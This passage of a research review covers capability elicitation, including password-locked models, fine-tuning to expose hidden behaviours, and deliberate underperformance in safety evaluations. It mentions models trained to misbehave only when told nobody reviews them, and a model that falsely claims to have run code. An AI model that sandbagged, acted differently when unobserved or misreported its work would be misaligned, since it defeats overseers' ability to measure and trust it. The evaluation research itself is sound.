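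The memorisation is hard to dispute, so a higher score on MATH-500 may not reflect better mathematics. But the arithmetic test doesn't rule out the other explanation. A long calculation needs different skills from a competition problem, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also tested the model on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Uninformative rewards changed accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

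Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers that seem to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. But this analysis treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper tries to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were probably new to Qwen because they don't appear in the model's listed training sources, but if the test problems had leaked, they could still distort the results.

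*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes a third explanation, in which the clipping effect is too small to matter and uninformative rewards can help any model that is already strong enough, including some outside the Qwen family. According to the review, the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. The response also varies by task within a single model. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on the other tasks.

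### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

If reinforcement learning works only on what a model already produces, it may never add a new ability. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yue and colleagues (2025). As Yang and Qu summarise their work, models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models catch up when both get many attempts, and solve more problems once the attempts number in the hundreds. With up to 1,024 attempts, only 0–1% of the problems in two mathematics tests were solved by the trained model but not by its base model.

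Qu warns that lucky guesses can inflate results like these. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by examining the reasoning in some of the base models' correct answers.

Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using only eight attempts per problem. The starting models already wrote out long reasoning before answering. Yang divided each change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts. Finishing comes from answering before the token limit, and reliability comes from being right more often once finished. Reach is the trained model's success on problems where its starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse, which is the starting model's success on problems where the trained model finished all eight and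 got every one wrong.

Reach, meaning the ability to solve problems the starting model could not, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, the gain was mainly in reliability. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and 3.5% of those apparent gains remained after more sampling or a closer reading.

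Because reach is a net figure, a model could learn to solve some new problems, lose the ability to solve others, and still score zero. Reach also excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens. Counting those as unsolved raises the figure for ProRL v2, a model given unusually long reinforcement learning, to 6.7 points. Yang argues that running out of tokens doesn't show a lack of knowledge, because the starting models solved most such problems when given more tokens.

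Language models compared right and wrong solutions to problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of its eight attempts, and identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 also appeared in the starting model's own attempts. This supports the claim that training made existing steps more reliable, but only for problems the starting model could already sometimes solve.

### A few decisions that change the rest

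Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on a small number of token choices. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of it.

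The base model could therefore continue a good solution much more often than it could find one. But the replacement tokens came from the trained model and affected everything after them, and the answers became almost twice as long. The result shows that the base model already had much of what the solutions required, although it may still have been unable to make the right choice at important points.

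Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, report that GRPO added relatively few new attention heads to the circuits for mathematical problems, and switched them on and off as the reward changed. Supervised fine-tuning added many more, and most of them remained. They conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. But their method for identifying important heads is not always reliable. In a 7-billion-weight model trained on another model's solutions, disabling the supposed reasoning heads raised scores on three of four tests.

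### Evidence that training adds something new

The clearest case on the other side comes from Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose task Qu adapted. As Qu describes it, they first taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the models could use this skill in new settings. Here a new ability means a combination that was absent from earlier training, however likely the model was to produce it by luck.

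Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. This improved success both with one attempt and with many. They count a gain as new if it remains when the base model gets many attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more consistent. Yang mentions Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that prolonged training increased the set of problems a model could solve. Wu and colleagues likewise report that correct rewards took Qwen past its earlier ceiling on the new arithmetic problems. They had estimated its ceiling on MATH-500 from 16 attempts.

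These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different tests for whether an ability is new. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 80%. Before training, the model would have a 96% chance of failing all eight attempts in Yang's test, a 73% chance of failing all 64 in Qu's, and a less than 1% chance of failing all 1,024 in Yue's. The same improvement would usually count as a new ability in Yang's and Qu's tests, but almost never in Yue's.

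Yang's test allowed only eight attempts, which should make it overcount new abilities, so it is more striking that it found few. But Yang's starting models had already learned from other models' long solutions, so they probably had most of the useful combinations, while Yuan and colleagues deliberately left those combinations out. Qu argues that such differences explain the conflicting results, and that no single answer holds for all models.

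The evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new combinations of skills is much stronger than the evidence that it can produce new component skills. In Qu's experiment, it greatly increased the number of combined problems that some models could solve, but none of the models that had seen only F discovered G through reward alone.

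## What can an evaluator conclude when elicitation fails or succeeds?

An evaluator who fails to elicit an ability usually has no independent way to check whether the model had it. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves and testing whether an elicitation method reveals it.

### Tests with a known hidden ability

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For example, a coding model with 7 billion weights learned to program like a model with 1 billion unless it was given the password. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

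For tasks with long answers, such as programs or worked solutions, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

The fine-tuning seems to have elicited these abilities rather than taught them. Training on examples from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others. Unlocking also carried over between mathematics and programming, even when each had a different password, and programming examples can hardly have taught a model competition mathematics. The researchers also trained the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing useful. Performance still rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, so almost any further training may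 weaken this kind of lock.

Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. After training on answers written by Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often much worse than they could with the password, and more examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of evaluations like one reported in 2024, in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples written by an earlier version of Claude.

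Reinforcement learning was less reliable still. In one version, the researchers had a locked model answer 640 problems, fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in code. In mathematics, the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Models locked to produce random text did not recover at all. All these models still had the ability, and the password would have brought it out.

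### Are locked abilities like unreached ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking the model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A locked model meets this definition by design, because the password is a reasonable prompt, but nobody knows whether such a prompt exists for an ordinary model.

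An ordinary model may also fail for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways, whereas a password lock can work like a single switch. The researchers had trained their strong models to do well on most of the tasks, so the good answers may have been unusually easy to recover.

They tested part of this concern on small transformers with 18 million weights, which had to apply a sequence of simple functions to a list of numbers. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned all the functions first and received the lock later through fine-tuning. The amount of data was still small, which is reassuring, although the task was artificial. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about facts that researchers hide with a single round of fine-tuning. Secrets that arise during longer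 and more varied training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to extract.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics, so the researchers did not have to train a model to hide information. These models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, so they evidently contained some of the facts. Worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects both made true answers more common, but no method eliminated the false ones.

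This test is more realistic, but not harder in every respect. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so ordinary sampling could already produce some of the facts. Training had suppressed these facts, whereas nobody had hidden the Wikipedia facts that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall in Calderon and colleagues' study. The type of obstacle can matter a great deal. For example, circuit breaking kept models from using a helpful document, but fine-tuning on unrelated text soon undid it.

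Locked models are therefore most useful as a minimum test for elicitation methods. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know a locked model has, its failure to find an ability in an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A method that passes may still miss abilities that are hard to elicit for reasons other than locking.

### Training only a small share of the parameters

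Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. They fine-tuned models on obvious examples of the behaviour but updated only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. They then calculated

recovered share = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them).

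In the first experiments, Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models. Only one model in each pair had a bad habit, such as failing to mention an obvious risk, and the habit appeared only when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) said that nobody would review the model's answers. They could not tell the two apart using ten prompting methods and 100 answers from each model. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden habit adopted it more strongly in all five pairs.

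The fraction of parameters that can change has to be in the right range. Almost any model can learn the behaviour if all its parameters can change, and no model learns much if too few can. The best range was usually 3–10% in these experiments, but it varied with the model and the behaviour.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Other researchers had discovered this with a large automated search for prompts. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

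However, these experiments concern what a model tends to do, not what it can do. At least 25% of Gemma 3's parameters had to be trainable for it to learn to answer English questions in Greek as fully as it did when all of them were. It can presumably write Greek when asked, so the difficulty came from an unfamiliar habit rather than a missing ability. Kane and colleagues also did not measure how often their method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. An evaluator could use the method to decide what to investigate further, but a negative result would not yet be good evidence that a model lacks an ability.

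### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^64. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can reject any p that would make 64 failures less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is

1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 4.6%.

The model might therefore solve the problem about once in 22 attempts. For n failures, the limit is roughly 3/n, so the evaluator would need about 3,000 failures to lower it to 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is about a 37% chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 attempts.

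A low success rate may offer little protection if users can try many times. At a rate of 4.6%, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. More generally, after n failures, the evaluator can't rule out that a user with k attempts has a success chance as high as

1 − 0.05^(k/n).

To conclude that a user's chance of succeeding is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the user might make, or about 580 for a user with ten attempts.

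These limits apply to one problem. If the model instead fails one attempt at each of 64 problems, the 4.6% limit applies to its average success rate on problems of that kind. The model might still solve one in 25 such problems on every attempt and never solve the others.

The calculation also covers only the method the evaluator tried. All 64 attempts may share a misleading prompt or a scoring program that rejects correct answers, and repeating the test thousands of times would not reveal the fault. Suppose 20 prompts look equally promising, but the model succeeds half the time with one of them and never with the others. An evaluator who picks one prompt at random and uses it 64 times has about a 5% chance of seeing a success. An evaluator who tries each prompt three times has an 87.5% chance, with only 60 attempts.

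### Failures that come from a small budget

Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens a model can use, and a model that runs out may look unable to do the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect in six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They estimated a typical token limit for each of five tests and compared the models' scores at that limit and at a larger one. They counted an attempt as successful if any answer the model submitted along the way was correct. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they used the best answer's score.

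| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
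| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample contained only 12 problems. Still, an evaluation with a typical budget would have missed a substantial part of what some models could do.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while the newer ones generally kept improving with larger ones. An evaluator who chose a budget because it was enough for an earlier model could therefore underestimate a newer model, and the error could grow with each generation.

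A model may not have reached its limit even when more tokens stop helping. On HealthBench, scores hardly rose when models were given more than the typical token budget, but letting them revise and resubmit answers raised the share that met the researchers' standard by about 14 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat a plateau as a property of their test procedure, and say that other tools or ways of dividing up the tokens might produce larger gains.

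### Successes that come from the evaluator

A success can also be misleading, because the evaluator may have supplied part of what the task requires. In the same study, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. With feedback, the model could discard a wrong answer without recognising the mistake on its own.

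Whether this help is unfair depends on how people will use the model. Someone attacking a computer system can often see whether an attack has worked, so a cybersecurity test with feedback may be realistic. A patient asking for a diagnosis has no such signal and may act on the first answer. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

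Luck is another possible explanation, so for part of their analysis the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five independent runs. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer in each run will succeed at least once in five runs about 23% of the time, but at least twice only about 2% of the time. The stricter rule can also miss real ability, since a model that can genuinely solve the task in 10% of runs will meet it only about 8% of the time.

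The model may also have seen the answers during training, as Qwen probably had with MATH-500. New problems of the same type and difficulty give a better test, especially if the evaluator writes them after the model's training cutoff.

If a model succeeds after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it the ability, even if the EDL is small. To check, an evaluator can give the same training to a similar model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as quickly, the training probably supplied most of what was missing. The same control is useful for soft prompts.

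A scaffold may supply a plan, correct errors or choose the best of several answers. The evaluator can find out how much the scaffold contributes by using it with a much weaker model. But if users will also have the scaffold, the risk depends on how well the model and scaffold perform together, whichever of them supplies the ability.

### Choosing the next test

Each outcome in the table has several possible causes, and the last column suggests how an evaluator might tell them apart.

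| Outcome | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts fail, but fine-tuning on a few examples works | The model had a latent capability; it lacked something small that the examples taught; or it had only misunderstood the answer format | Repeat the training with shuffled answers, which still teach the format, and on a similar model that lacks the ability. Then test on questions whose content the examples don't cover |
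| The model has the component skills but fails the whole task | It can't combine the skills; small errors accumulate over many steps; or it runs out of tokens | Supply the first few steps of a correct solution, check each later step separately, and raise the token limit |
| The model succeeds when the prompt supplies the relevant facts | It lacked the facts; it had stored them but couldn't recall them; or the document gave away the answer | Use a related passage that omits the facts, then ask questions that require the model to apply the facts rather than repeat them |
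| Nothing works | The model lacks prerequisite structure; it succeeds too rarely to notice; it responds poorly to training; or the test is faulty | Use the same procedure on a model that is known to have the ability, make more attempts with varied methods, and fine-tune an earlier checkpoint |

Qu proposed the first test in the second row. If the model still fails when given the early steps, the evaluator should check whether the model can use each skill in that setting.

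In the last row, the evaluator can check for a faulty test by trying the procedure on a model known to have the ability, such as a password-locked model. If the procedure fails there too, the evaluator has learned little about the original model. Sullivan and colleagues had no such control for the chick's optic vesicle.

An outcome can also have more than one cause. If a model lacks a fact and also can't apply it, supplying the fact alone changes nothing, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the fact was irrelevant. Some of the remedies are therefore worth trying together, even when each has failed separately.

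### When failed elicitation can limit risk

To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer has to infer from test results a limit on what the model could do when deployed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this inference is justified. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security flaws that a model might insert into a company's code each month. Next, the developer builds a test task that resembles the harmful one and tries to elicit the model's best performance on it. Finally, the developer estimates from the result how much harm the model could do.

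The developer asks a team of testers to stand in for the people who might misuse the model. Their result puts an upper limit on the risk only if they have at least as much skill and time as the real attackers. A hundred full-time contractors might well outmatch the few individuals who would attempt a terrorist attack alone, but they would not outmatch everyone who works on openly released models.

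Elicitation methods also improve, so a result that was adequate at release may not stay adequate. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as methods advance. This works only if the developer still controls the model, because nobody can withdraw weights that are already public or stolen.

The model might also perform better in use than it did in the test, even without a more skilful user. Redwood Research argues that a developer who relied on prompting should first list the reasons the model might underperform, such as avoiding harmful tasks or imitating a typical human answer instead of giving the best one it can. The developer can then train a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests. If a cause of underperformance affects many tasks, this training will probably encounter and remove it. The developer still needs separate evidence that no narrower cause remains.

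If the developer used fine-tuning for the particular task, the argument depends on three conditions:

1. Anything that lowers performance on the test tasks also lowers it on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If a problem affects only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, where training can't correct the problem directly.

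2. The training signal favours the model's best performance. This can fail if the model's best strategy differs from the one that human experts demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training them to work like people might therefore make them worse.

3. Training removes the cause of the poor performance. It may not do so if good examples are expensive and the developer can afford only a few. Some abilities may also be hard to train directly. A future model might learn from its own experience over a month of work, although developers had trained it only on shorter tasks.

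Results from password-locked models support the third condition when the examples are good, and show how the second can fail when the examples are poor. But Redwood Research points out that researchers designed every model in such tests to underperform. The tests also can't show whether a method would recover an ability nobody has yet observed, because researchers need to know how well the unlocked model performs. A model might also underperform deliberately in an evaluation, which would make all these conditions harder to establish.

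Redwood Research treats the effectiveness of elicitation as an empirical question and recommends a safety margin for what the evaluator may have missed. This seems right, but the margin is hard to set because an evaluator can calculate the sampling error in 64 attempts but not the chance that a better prompt or training method exists. The best guide may be how much earlier improvements in elicitation methods raised the scores of comparable models.

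### What current rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has detailed requirements for elicitation. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

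The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Evaluators should adjust the computing budget, scaffold and tools, and use both prompt engineering and fine-tuning. They must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, a requirement similar to Redwood Research's condition for the team of testers. They must also match the tools and scaffolds the company expects people to use with the model.

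The code also covers some practical reasons elicitation fails. Evaluators must have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to fix software bugs and refusals that lower scores. They should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and to its internal states where appropriate. The code gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable evaluation period for most risks.

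The code is less specific about statistics. It suggests that companies show the quality of an evaluation by using large enough samples, measuring statistical power and keeping test questions out of the training data. It leaves the company and its evaluators to judge how many failures are enough. For a dangerous task that a user could attempt many times, 64 failures would be far too few.

The code normally requires companies to use independent evaluators as well as their own, but it exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Scores alone would be a poor basis for the exemption, because a model with a lower score can gain more from further training. The code reduces this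 problem by requiring the same standard of elicitation for the benchmarks, but a difference that nobody has looked for wouldn't disqualify a model.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is a checklist for researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, where several of McFadyen's team work. They have to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and prevent test answers from leaking into the material used to develop the elicitation method. They also have to find and fix glaring failures, such as a model misusing its tools, before they draw conclusions. The institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

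The institute's researchers report failed experiments internally as well as successful ones. This should make later failures easier to interpret, because a method's failure is stronger evidence when the method has often worked on similar models than when it has no record. Outside reviewers need the same information to judge a company's negative results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, provides for external review of the company's risk reports and covers the reviewers' access.

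McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance across a range of computing budgets and describe their full procedure, instead of reporting a single score. For a negative result, the description would include the prompts and training methods tried, the number of attempts with each, and whether the same procedure had succeeded on a model known to have the ability. A reader could then see whether the model had failed under conditions like those in which people would use it.
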